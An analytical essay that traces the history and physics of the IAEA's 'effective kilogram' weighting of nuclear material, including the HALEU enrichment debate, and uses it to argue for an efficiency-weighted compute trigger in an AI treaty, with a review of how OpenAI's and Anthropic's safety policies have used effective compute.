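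Even after termination, a state may still have obligations. *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, by Hogue, Moran and colleagues, describes termination as the end of all reporting and verification in a state that has only a comprehensive agreement. But the IAEA now generally attaches conditions when the waste is bound into a solid such as cement or glass. The state must tell the agency where the waste is and report any move. It must also give notice of any plan to recover the material, and put it back under safeguards before recovery starts. Under an additional protocol, states must report the location or further processing of intermediate- and high-level waste that contains plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233.

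### Calculating a limit for waste

Hogue and colleagues, who work at American nuclear laboratories and a university, propose a way to replace negotiation with a calculation. They start from uranium ore containing 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne, because a state that wanted uranium secretly could mine it. They then compare the effort of getting nuclear material out of the ore with the effort of getting it out of waste, in five steps: preparing the waste, crushing it, dissolving it, separating the nuclear material and converting that to oxide. The highest concentration at which safeguards may end is

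T = c × W × (the sum over the five steps of k × E × H × V)

- T is in grams of nuclear material per tonne of waste.
- W is the weight of one significant quantity: 8 kg for plutonium, 10,000 kg for natural uranium, 1,500 kg for uranium at 5% and about 28 kg at 90%.
- k is the step's share of the work for ore: 0.05, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20, in order.
- E is the effort the step takes for this waste, on a scale where ore is 100.
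- H allows for radiation: 1 for an open room, 5 for a sealed glove box and 20 for a hot cell.
- V is the volume that workers must handle, relative to ore.
- c is a constant that makes the answer for ore come out at 1,000, which requires a value of 0.001.

For waste set in cement, cutting off the container doubles the effort of the first step but doesn't change the others. The sum rises from 100 to 105, so the limit for natural uranium is 0.001 × 10,000 × 105, or 1,050 grams per tonne. Combustible waste has a lower limit because burning it leaves a small volume of ash, which makes the later steps easier. The table gives the limits in grams per tonne for the combinations that Hogue and colleagues published.

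| Waste | Natural uranium | Uranium at 5% | Uranium at 90% | Plutonium | Waste holding one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set in cement | 1,050 | 160 | 3 | – | 9,500 tonnes |
| High-level waste in ceramic | – | 4,160 | 80 | 22 | 360 tonnes |
| Loose combustible waste | 350 | 50 | 1 | – | 29,000 tonnes |

The high limits for ceramic come mostly from the factor of 20 for the hot cell. The published figures are consistent with applying that factor to only the first four steps, presumably because separation has removed most of the radioactivity before the last step.

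These numbers are much less certain than the formula makes them look. The effort scores are expert judgement, and Hogue and colleagues call them initial estimates. They leave out the work of acquiring and installing equipment. They also don't reflect a 2016 recommendation by experts the IAEA consulted that recovering enriched uranium or plutonium from waste should take ten times the effort of producing similar material from ore. Moran had earlier estimated, in *Concentration Criteria for the Termination of International Safeguards on Nuclear Material Discards*, that deterring secret recovery would take a margin of about that size. Applying the tenfold margin would lower the limit for 90% enriched uranium in cement from 3 grams per tonne to 0.3.

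Hogue and colleagues considered using effective kilograms for W, but used significant quantities because earlier studies had. If W were the weight of material that counts as one effective kilogram, the limit for natural uranium would stay the same, since ten tonnes is one unit on either scale. In cement, the limit for uranium enriched to 5% would fall from 160 to 42 grams per tonne, and the limit for uranium enriched to 90% would fall from 3 to about 0.13 grams per tonne. The limit for plutonium in ceramic would fall from 22 to under 3 grams per tonne.

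### Different weights for different decisions

A kilogram of uranium enriched to 20% thus counts as 0.04 kg when a state has to give notice of a shipment and as 0.2 kg when it asks for an exemption. In the proposed calculation for waste, it counts as 1/125 of a significant quantity. The 1968 rulebook has another method for states that want to end safeguards on one lot of material by substituting another lot of the same element. The substitute must contain at least as much fissionable material by weight, at a similar or higher concentration, and the rule does not combine weight and concentration into one score.

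Using different rules is untidy but mostly sensible. A shipment below the notice limit still appears in the state's monthly reports, whereas exempt material drops out of the accounts, so it is reasonable for low-enriched uranium to count five times as heavily towards the exemption limit as towards the notice limit. A compute treaty could likewise use one efficiency weight to trigger notification and a more cautious one to decide which developers are exempt from inspection. States might accept that more easily than a single weight for every purpose, although they would have more numbers to argue over.

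## Where the weights came from and how well they follow the hazard

The weights are older than the name "effective kilogram". They go back at least to early 1960, before the IAEA had adopted any safeguards rules. That January, its Board of Governors set up a group of experts from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to redraft a proposal. The group met eleven times in six days in February.

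### Two tonnes for 200 grams

*The Agency's Functions Under Articles III.A.5 and 6 and XII* (IAEA, 1960, GOV/510) proposed that safeguards should apply to nuclear material supplied by the agency once a state's peaceful holdings passed 2 tonnes of natural uranium. A state could hold enriched uranium, plutonium or uranium-233 in place of any part of that amount. A footnote set the rate at 200 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or fully enriched uranium for the whole 2 tonnes. The limit for depleted uranium and thorium was 4 tonnes.

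Two tonnes is 10,000 times 200 grams. A kilogram of natural uranium therefore counted as 0.0001 kilograms of plutonium, and a kilogram of depleted uranium or thorium counted as half as much. The definition of the effective kilogram still includes these factors.

The group also proposed a higher set of limits, up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 1,000 grams of fully enriched uranium. A state with holdings between the lower and upper limits would have only "nominal" safeguards, with one routine report a year and no routine inspections.

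The experts disagreed about whether these figures were sound. The Brazilian representative accepted the tonnages to avoid delaying the work, but was not ready to give technical reasons why they should not be higher. The French representative saw a technical justification for the lower limits but did not think the upper ones had the same support. Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union put on record their view that it was technically impossible to set universal limits in advance. The Czechoslovak and Soviet representatives wanted the board to decide each case separately, whereas the British representative worried that the draft left too much for the board to decide that way. India also objected on commercial grounds, because it regarded natural uranium and thorium as ordinary articles of trade that should be free of all safeguards.

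One of the figures was a typing error. The chairman, G. Randers, had understood that the upper limits for depleted uranium and thorium would be 20 tonnes, double the limit for natural uranium. Someone typed 10, and nobody corrected it at any of the eleven meetings. Randers left the wrong number in the report and added a footnote advising the board to consider changing it. The rules the board approved the next year have 20 tonnes.

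The 200-gram figure came up again in the rule for how often inspectors should visit a reactor. The rule was meant to keep measurement errors from adding up to more than a fixed amount of plutonium or fully enriched uranium between visits. France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States thought this amount should be 200 grams. The group as a whole could not agree, so the draft has a row of zeros in place of the number.

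The weights were a rough compromise among experts who disagreed about whether such numbers could exist. That history gives them very little authority, though it does not make them wrong.

### From equivalent kilograms to effective kilograms

The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), also known as INFCIRC/26, was the agency's first set of safeguards rules. An appendix gives the formula for partly enriched uranium. With e for the enrichment as a fraction, the weight equivalent to 200 grams of fully enriched uranium is

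0.2 / e^2 kilograms.

That is 5 kg at 20% enrichment and 125 kg at 4%. The 1961 rules also used the scale to limit routine inspections. They allowed one for a reactor using between one and five "equivalent kilograms" a year, and another for each further five, up to six inspections at 30. The revised system of 1965 called the unit the effective kilogram. The IAEA's 1968 rulebook kept these steps and added more, and the comprehensive agreements of the 1970s adopted the unit.

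The exemption limits changed in a less obvious way. In 1961 a state could have 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium free of safeguards. The later rule, now in paragraph 37 of the model agreement, allows one weighted kilogram. For a weight M of uranium below 20%, the limit is

M × 5 × e^2 = 1, so M = 1 / (5 × e^2) = 0.2 / e^2.

This is exactly the 1961 formula. The factor of five cancels the increase from 200 grams to one kilogram, so the exempt amounts for uranium enriched up to 20% did not change. Above 20%, the later rule counts the weight times the enrichment, e, which raised the limit by a factor of 5e. Oddly, the drafters relaxed the rule most for the material closest to use in a weapon. The exempt amount of uranium rose from just under 1 kg to 2.2 kg at 45% enrichment and from 0.23 kg to 1.08 kg at 93%, and the limit for plutonium rose fivefold.

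In the 1960 report, the 1961 rules and the 1968 rulebook, the IAEA gives no reason for squaring the enrichment. The drafters may have used the square only to connect two points, the 1960 limit of 2 tonnes for uranium with up to 1% uranium-235 and 200 grams at 100%. Between those points the enrichment rises by a factor of 100 and the permitted weight falls by a factor of 10,000, or 100 squared, so the only single power of the enrichment that connects them is the second. But the drafters could instead have started with a square that somebody had taken from weapons physics and used it to calculate the 2-tonne limit.

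### The square against critical mass

If the square does come from physics, critical mass is the obvious source. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define the bare critical mass as the mass of a solid sphere, at normal density and with nothing around it to reflect neutrons, in which each fission causes exactly one more. A reflector sends escaping neutrons back into the sphere, so less mass is needed.

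*Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) describes the effective kilogram as the IAEA's rule of thumb for a "bomb's worth" of uranium at different enrichments. The paper complains about careless conversions, such as the White House's announcement that more than 400 kg of high-enriched uranium, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs", had been removed from other countries. The White House apparently divided 400 by 25, but the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg refers to the uranium-235 alone. At the paper's assumed average enrichment of 36%, 400 kg contains 144 kg of uranium-235, or just under six significant quantities. The same material is about 52 effective kilograms, which the paper treats as enough for two bombs. That figure is not official either, because the IAEA does not define a significant quantity in effective kilograms.

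They also give critical masses for uranium with a reflector: 28 kg at 90% enrichment and about 400 kg at 20%. They call the relation roughly inverse proportion, but their own numbers contradict this. Inverse proportion would give only 126 kg at 20%. Fitting a power of the enrichment to the two figures gives

ln(400 / 28) / ln(0.90 / 0.20) = 1.77,

which is much nearer to the square.

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, calculated critical masses across the range of enrichments by simulating neutrons on a computer. If weighting by the square of enrichment were exactly right, one critical mass would equal the same number of effective kilograms at every enrichment. The table shows how close the results come to this for Glaser's thinnest reflector.

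| Enrichment | Critical mass | Effective kilograms in one critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22.3 kg | 19.3 |
| 70% | 36.5 kg | 17.9 |
| 45% | 80.5 kg | 16.3 |
| 30% | 171 kg | 15.4 |
| 19.75% | 403 kg | 15.7 |
| 15% | 758 kg | 17.1 |

The critical mass grows by a factor of 34 from the top of the table to the bottom, while the last column stays between 15 and 20. This is a very good fit for a formula that an inspector can work out on paper. The fit is looser under other conditions. With no reflector, one critical mass comes to 46 effective kilograms at 93% enrichment and 30 at 15%. Between 19.75% and 93%, the exponent that best fits Glaser's figures ranges from about 1.6 to 1.9, depending on the reflector.

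The weights stop tracking critical mass at low enrichments. At 10%, Glaser lists the critical mass as very large, except with the thicker reflectors, and at 6% or below uranium has no bare critical mass. No quantity of ordinary reactor fuel, at 3 to 5%, will explode. Yet a tonne at 4% still counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, and the factor for natural uranium isn't zero. In this range, the weight must stand for what a state could make from the material.

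Critical mass is also an incomplete measure of how useful uranium is in a weapon, so Glaser applied a second factor for the poorer performance of less enriched material. This factor falls from 1 at 93% enrichment to 0.45 at 45% and 0.16 at 19.75%. With both adjustments and Glaser's thickest reflector, a kilogram at 19.75% is worth about 1/77 of a kilogram at 93%. Squaring the enrichment, as the effective kilogram does, gives 1/22. The combined adjustment is closer to a cube than to a square, so the effective kilogram probably overrates uranium near 20% for use without further enrichment. Glaser warns that the analysis is highly simplified and the choice of factors somewhat arbitrary, so there is no more reason to trust the cube than the square.

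### The work already done

A state with an enrichment plant need not use the uranium as it stands. Engineers measure the effort of enriching in separative work units. They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its enrichment x,

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)),

and the work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f).

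P, T and F are the weights of the product, the depleted waste (called tails) and the feed, and p, t and f are their enrichments. If the tails contain 0.25% uranium-235, making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes about 201 kg of natural uranium and 216 units of work. If a plant does this in two stages with the same tails enrichment in both, the total work is the same. The next table shows how much of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches each intermediate enrichment. It also gives the effective kilograms in that uranium as a share of the 0.865 in the finished kilogram.

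| Starting material | Weight needed for 1 kg at 93% | Work already done | Effective kilograms, as a share of the product's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 201 kg | 0% | 2% |
| Uranium at 4% | 24.7 kg | 67% | 5% |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.7 kg | 91% | 22% |
| Uranium at 60% | 1.55 kg | 97.5% | 65% |

Two thirds of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 4% uranium-235, the grade of ordinary reactor fuel. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4% there are 24, and at 20% there are four, so the plant removes most of the unwanted atoms early.

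Squaring the enrichment does not track the work needed to reach it. A kilogram at 4% takes about 1/37 as much separative work to produce as a kilogram at 93%, but it counts as only 1/541 as many effective kilograms. Iran's 440 kg at 60% needed only another 2.5% of the work to reach 93%, but that step would have increased its effective kilograms by about half. A weight based on separative work would rise only a little faster than enrichment, roughly as enrichment to the power of 1.1.

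The right exponent depends on what the holder can do, so no single exponent suits every holder. The square is about right or too gentle for a holder with no enrichment plant, and much too steep for one with a hidden plant. It lies between the exponents that would suit each, but the early documents contain no sign that anyone chose it for that reason.

Low-enriched uranium can also lead to a bomb by a second route, making plutonium in a reactor, and for this route squaring the enrichment gives lower weights to fuels that yield more plutonium. Glaser modelled a 30-megawatt research reactor with fuels of different enrichments, each burned until 40% of the uranium-235 was gone. With fuel at 93%, the reactor needs 30.6 kg of uranium a year, or 26.5 effective kilograms, and its spent fuel contains only 0.08 kg of plutonium. With fuel at 5%, it needs 463 kg a year, or about 1.2 effective kilograms,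 and its spent fuel contains 3 kg of plutonium. The plutonium counts in full once it exists, but the count for the fresh fuel does not include it. Glaser found that if the holder can extract and use both metals, the total strategic value of the fuel is lowest at an enrichment of 15 to 20%. Below that range, plutonium dominates the total. Glaser therefore defended the existing practice of fuelling research reactors with uranium just under 20%.

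### Significant quantities and the American formula

The IAEA's significant quantities provide another check on the weights. One significant quantity comes to 25 × e effective kilograms for high-enriched uranium and 75 × e for low-enriched uranium.

| Material | One significant quantity | In effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 |
| Uranium at 90% | 27.8 kg | 22.5 |
| Uranium at 20% | 125 kg | 5 |
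| Uranium just under 20% | 375 kg | 15 |
| Uranium at 4% | 1,875 kg | 3 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 |

The last column ranges from 1 to 22.5. If the two measures agreed, it would be constant. The jump at 20% comes from the significant quantity, which triples there. The figures at the bottom are low because the agency allows for further enrichment. The significant quantity of natural uranium, ten tonnes, contains about 71 kg of uranium-235, almost the same as the significant quantity of low-enriched uranium.

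The top two rows show a more obvious fault. A state has to give notice of an export above one effective kilogram. That is an eighth of a significant quantity for plutonium but less than a twentieth of a significant quantity for 90% enriched uranium, so the rule is stricter for uranium, although a bomb needs much less plutonium. The mismatch dates from 1960, when the working group gave plutonium and fully enriched uranium the same weight per gram. With the same reflector as in the first table, Glaser's critical mass is 5.5 kg for weapon-grade plutonium and 22.3 kg for 93% enriched uranium. A weight based on either critical masses or significant quantities would count a kilogram of plutonium as three or four kilograms of pure uranium-235.

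American rules on guarding nuclear material come closer here. They have a weighted unit of their own, the formula quantity, which determines where the strictest protection against theft begins. A site has a formula quantity when this sum reaches 5,000 grams:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium).

Uranium counts toward the sum only if it is enriched to 20% or more. Two kilograms of plutonium reach the threshold on their own, as do 5.4 kg of uranium enriched to 93% or 25 kg enriched to 20%. These amounts equal 2, 4.6 and 1 effective kilograms, respectively.

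Unlike the effective kilogram, the American formula gives plutonium extra weight. As under the exemption rule, diluting uranium from 93% to 20% does not reduce the total, but below 20% the weight drops to zero. A tonne of uranium at 19.75% contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235 and adds nothing to a formula quantity, yet it counts as 39 effective kilograms and 2.6 significant quantities. American rules require some protection for such material in a lower category, but no amount of it reaches the top category.

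### Uranium just below 20%

This hardly mattered until recently, because nobody had much uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Now many designers of small reactors want this material, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and most of them favour 19.75%.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the 20% line is too high. One of the five was Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. They estimated that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred kilograms to a tonne at 19.75% could match the Hiroshima explosion. The US government was funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would hold several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. The five called for a new study by the US weapons laboratories. In the meantime, they favoured keeping reactor fuel below 10 to 12%, or guarding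 larger stocks of HALEU as strictly as bomb material.

Kemp and colleagues' account of the line's origin resembles that of the 1960 weights. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, drawing on studies at Los Alamos, concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was unusable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of research reactor fuel enriched up to 20% if the quantities stayed small, partly because lower enrichments would make the reactors more expensive. Domestic security rules later exempted uranium below 20% in any amount. Kemp and colleagues could not establish why, because the details remain classified. They suspect that regulators did not expect anyone to collect enough HALEU for a weapon, and that the industry expected to move to plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have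 made HALEU seem a minor worry.

Glaser's defence of 19.75% fuel does not really conflict with this. The research reactor in that study uses about 136 kg of the fuel a year, much less than the several hundred kilograms that concern Kemp and colleagues. An enrichment limit that is adequate for small holdings can be inadequate for large ones.

In a sharp reply, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) found the technical case unconvincing and thought Kemp and colleagues had quoted their main witness selectively. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the Los Alamos division that designed weapons, had told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in theory, but he had added that the penalties were "quite tremendous". Cosgrove and Read also disputed a single-sentence claim by Kemp and colleagues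 that many reactor designs could work with a lower enrichment limit. They replied that some of the smallest reactors would become unworkable, and that fast reactors, which run on unslowed neutrons and need more fissile fuel, would have to use plutonium instead, which seems unlikely to help non-proliferation.

The American Nuclear Society (2024) pointed to over sixty years of HALEU use in research reactors with no evidence of attempted diversion. It objected most to the idea that the United States might redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own rather than through the IAEA. It also called the paper's claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported. The diversion record is reassuring for research reactors but is weak evidence about power reactors, which would hold tonnes of HALEU.

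Both sides did agree that someone with access to secret data should study the question, and according to the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, all the articles in the exchange recommended that it evaluate the risk. In January 2025 its head, Jill Hruby, announced that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. Hruby named the factors that matter as the type of reactor and the fuel's enrichment level, quantity and form. The effective kilogram accounts for only two of these, enrichment level and quantity.

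Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, returned to the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025. He had found a newly declassified document, nearly fifty years old, on the "murky origins" of the IAEA's system (quoted in Salisbury CND's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, 2025). Lyman argued that the document strengthened the case for concern about HALEU. In passing, he described the significant quantity as roughly the amount needed for one Nagasaki-like weapon.

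Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, praises the article but rejects that description, along with the common belief that the figure is the minimum for a bomb. Moore points instead to the IAEA's own, more cautious definition and to the figure's use in setting goals for inspectors. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA halved its figure to match, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it does not have the money to do so. Changing the number is therefore a political matter. Moore accepts that the system would arguably have a gap if a state could divert enough for a weapon without passing the present threshold.

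Moore and Lyman disagree less than it seems, because Moore is right about the definition and Lyman's point about HALEU doesn't depend on it. One significant quantity of uranium at 19.75% is 380 kg, which is towards the lower end of what Kemp and colleagues think a weapon would need. They mainly dispute the IAEA's timing. The agency treats HALEU as indirect-use material and assumes that a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn it into weapon components. If HALEU can go into a weapon without further enrichment, the right figure is closer to the days or weeks that the agency assumes for high-enriched uranium, and inspectors would have to visit much more often.

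The effective kilogram holds up fairly well in this dispute because it has no threshold at 20% enrichment. A kilogram at 19.75% counts as 0.039 and one at 20% as 0.040, and a reactor core with five tonnes of HALEU comes to 195 effective kilograms whether or not anyone calls the fuel weapons-usable. From about 15% enrichment upwards, the unit is a good guide to how many critical masses of uranium a state has. It is a poor guide to the relative danger of plutonium, and a worse one to how quickly a state with centrifuges could turn reactor fuel into a bomb. Its weights for natural uranium and thorium are little more than conventions. These faults are tolerable mainly because its uses don't require much precision. Even if plutonium ought to count three or four times as heavily, notice would still come in time under a rule that requires it at an eighth of a significant quantity. A rule triggered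 at exactly the amount needed for one weapon would require much more accurate weights.

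## The case for a weighted compute trigger

Safeguards can still use weights from 1960 because uranium has not changed since then. With training, the same number of operations can produce a more capable model each year as methods improve. States would agree to notify or license large training runs because of what the finished models might do, such as help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A fixed compute trigger would therefore come to permit more than the treaty's parties intended.

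The problem is worse under a treaty than under a voluntary policy, because a binding limit gives developers a reason to work around it. Heim and Koessler regard training compute as fairly hard to evade, since a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model, as long as the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. But a raw limit gives developers a reason to change them, because every gain in efficiency lets a laboratory train a stronger model without notifying anyone. Laboratories near the limit would therefore put more effort into efficiency. Under a weighted limit, the same gain raises the run's count, so it doesn't help the laboratory avoid notification, provided that inspectors know about the gain.

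### Defining the weight

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by an efficiency weight:

E = w × C

C is the number of operations in the run. The weight w compares the developer's method with a reference method that the parties have fixed in advance:

w = C_ref / C

C_ref is the number of operations that the reference method would need to reach the same performance. Substituting the second formula into the first cancels C and leaves E = C_ref, so a run's effective compute is a measure of performance, expressed in FLOP.

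This would be useless as an early trigger if everyone had to wait for the finished model. A developer can instead estimate the weight from small runs before the large one starts:

1. The parties specify the reference method in full, including the architecture, the training algorithm, the data and the ratio of data to parameters. They also choose a measure of performance, such as the loss on a fixed body of text.
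2. Someone trains a series of models of increasing size with the reference method and plots their loss against the compute used.
3. The developer trains a few small models with its own method and records their loss on the same text.
4. For each small model, the curve shows how much compute the reference method needs for the same loss. If the developer used 10^21 FLOP and the curve gives 9 × 10^21, the weight is 9.
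5. The developer multiplies the planned compute of the large run by that weight.

On a graph with a logarithmic scale for compute, a better method's curve lies to the left of the reference curve, and the distance between them is the logarithm of the weight. If that distance is the same everywhere, the weight is the same for runs of every size. The last step relies on a constant weight, because in the example it applies a weight measured at 10^21 FLOP to a run that may be ten thousand times as large.

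The effective kilogram has a fixed reference too, because every other material is in effect measured against plutonium. But no nuclear material has a factor above 1, so weighting never increases a quantity. Efficiency weights have no such ceiling. A method ten times as efficient as the reference has a weight of 10, and a later one may have a weight of 50. The weights would keep growing as long as the parties kept the same reference.

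### Two training runs

Suppose a treaty requires notice of any run above 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP. One developer plans run A with the reference method. Another plans run B, which is smaller but uses methods nine times as efficient.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency weight | 1 | 9 |
| Effective compute | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Weighted trigger of 5 × 10^25 | No notice | Notice |
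| Raw limit of 2 × 10^25 | Notice | No notice |

The raw limit catches run A, which produced the weaker model, and misses run B, whose model matches what the reference method would produce with three times run A's compute. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because any raw limit low enough to catch B also catches A.

The weighted trigger sets a different raw limit for each training method, equal to the trigger divided by the method's weight. The limit is 5 × 10^25 operations for the reference method and about 5.6 × 10^24 for the methods in run B. When a developer finds a better method, that method gets a lower raw limit without any amendment. This is attractive in a treaty, because treaty terms can go unrevised for a long time. The safeguards agreements still contain factors that a committee settled in six days.

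The argument for weighting compute is that a threshold should follow the risk as closely as possible. The drawback is that a weighted threshold relies on an estimate, because w is hard to define. The number of operations in a run is fairly simple to determine, and two honest auditors should get nearly the same answer.

A raw limit implicitly gives every method a weight of 1, which for run B is too low by a factor of nine. An estimated weight can be inexact and still do better. Run B stays above the trigger as long as inspectors put its weight above 5, so they could underestimate it by more than 40% and still get the right answer. This is probably the best argument for weighting, but it would fail if the errors were large and all in one direction, which is a real danger when the developer supplies the measurements and prefers a low figure.

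Weighting does not make compute a better predictor of specific abilities. A dangerous ability absent from one model could still appear in a model trained with only four times as much compute, whether raw or effective.

Weighting would also cover more developers with modest resources, a drawback that raw limits largely avoid. A raw limit falls mainly on developers who can afford very large runs, but run B costs only about a third as much as run A on the same chips. Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing and better methods to bring more developers with modest resources within the scope of any given threshold, and they count this as a reason to consider raising thresholds over time. A weighted trigger would instead lower the raw limit as methods improve. Its defenders can answer that a low training cost doesn't make a model less capable, just as a kilogram of plutonium counts the same in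 a university laboratory as in a large plant. That seems right about the hazard, but the agency would still have more developers to supervise.

### Faster chips and better methods

"Efficiency" can refer to the chips or to the training method, and only the second belongs in a count of operations.

Faster chips do not change how many operations a training run needs. A run of 10^25 operations that would occupy 53,000 Nvidia A100 chips for a week could be done in the same time on about 18,000 chips three times as fast, which would save the developer money and electricity. The operation count already reflects chip speed, so a treaty that multiplied it by a factor for better chips would count speed twice.

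Hardware efficiency matters in rules about what a developer owns or spends. If a treaty allowed each company 50,000 AI chips, a company could triple its computing within the limit by switching to chips three times as fast. To prevent this, the treaty would have to weight each chip by its performance, as export rules already do. A spending limit would also loosen, because a dollar buys more operations each year. The reporting rule for computing clusters in the 2023 US executive order on AI avoided the problem by using operations per second, which already accounts for chip speed.

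Number format is a harder case. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Chips designed for the shorter formats typically perform about twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. But coarser rounding can also make training less effective, so that each operation contributes less to the finished model.

Heim and Koessler count all operations without specifying whether they are floating-point or integer. At least one draft treaty instead defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, which developers do in 16 bits or fewer.

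Counting each operation in proportion to its bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, would make a trigger based on ability undercount low-precision training. If a developer switched from 16 to 8 bits and needed 10% more operations to reach the same loss, the run would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^25. Counting by bits would reduce it to the equivalent of 5.5 × 10^24 16-bit operations, though the model would be just as good.

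The efficiency weight accounts for the change without a separate factor. If the original 16-bit method was the reference, the weight falls from 1 to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the effective compute stays at 10^25. The parties only have to specify the number format when they describe the reference method.

Training after the main run fits the formula less well. Heim and Koessler point out that the known scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no similar curve for weighting later refinements. Other companies may also refine the same model many times after its release. A treaty could leave these refinements out of the weight and cover them with a separate rule, and one AI company has tried a similar approach.

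### What AI companies did with it

Developers used effective compute in their own voluntary safety policies ahead of any treaty. These policies commit a company to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when the tests find them. A company can't run every test every day, but if it waits until training is over it may find a dangerous ability too late, so its policy needs a rule for when to test.

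OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's interval and contrasted it with Anthropic's commitment to test at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's early framework also referred to effective compute.

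OpenAI's separate mention of breakthroughs makes sense as a precaution, even though a better algorithm should raise effective compute anyway. Nobody knows the weight of a new method until someone has compared it with an old one, and a company may want to test its model before then. A treaty with a weighted trigger might need a similar clause for methods that have no agreed weight yet.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy, keeping the fourfold step and adding an alternative of six months of accumulated improvements made after pre-training. It measured those improvements by elapsed time instead of converting them into FLOP. Anthropic lengthened the period from three months because frequent testing had taken time its teams could have spent testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished one round of tests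 three days late.

According to the same history, Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, a margin of further scaling between the model under test and the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards. In one area the company had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, which it considered a minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic could specify a multiple of compute, but it couldn't say with confidence how much ability that multiple would add. States choosing a treaty trigger would face the same uncertainty, whether they counted raw or effective FLOP.

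Both companies later dropped the intervals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases testing on what the company plans to do with a model. It covers every frontier model meant for outside release, agents that substantially extend what AI systems can do, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI does not explain why it dropped its interval, but the framework says that advances in reasoning can bring new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so the company was releasing better models more often. That is a likely reason for the change, because an interval tied to growth in training compute is a poor guide to when such a model needs testing.

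OpenAI's most serious decisions now depend on measured ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company based this on further evaluations of Astra's abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The framework may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

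OpenAI still uses compute thresholds where the law requires them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules, and applies to the models covered by those rules. OpenAI notes in the document that this framework depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. The legal thresholds are set in raw operations.

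The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy no longer includes the fourfold step. Its list of changes gives no specific reason for the removal, but does record a complete rewrite in February 2026.

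The policy still uses effective compute to describe the pace of progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. According to a footnote, if a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3, or 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81. Algorithmic efficiency is the only weight in this calculation, and better chips count only through the additional compute they make possible. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", although part of the difficulty is deciding how much of any speed-up is due to AI.

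The companies' retreat from effective compute is weaker evidence against a weighted treaty trigger than it first appears, because a company can test its own models whenever it likes and so has less need of a proxy. A treaty that requires notice before training begins must rely on a forecast, since there is no model to test yet. OpenAI's reason for testing more often is more worrying, because if developers can add a great deal of ability with little extra training, a weight measured in small pre-training runs will not reflect it.

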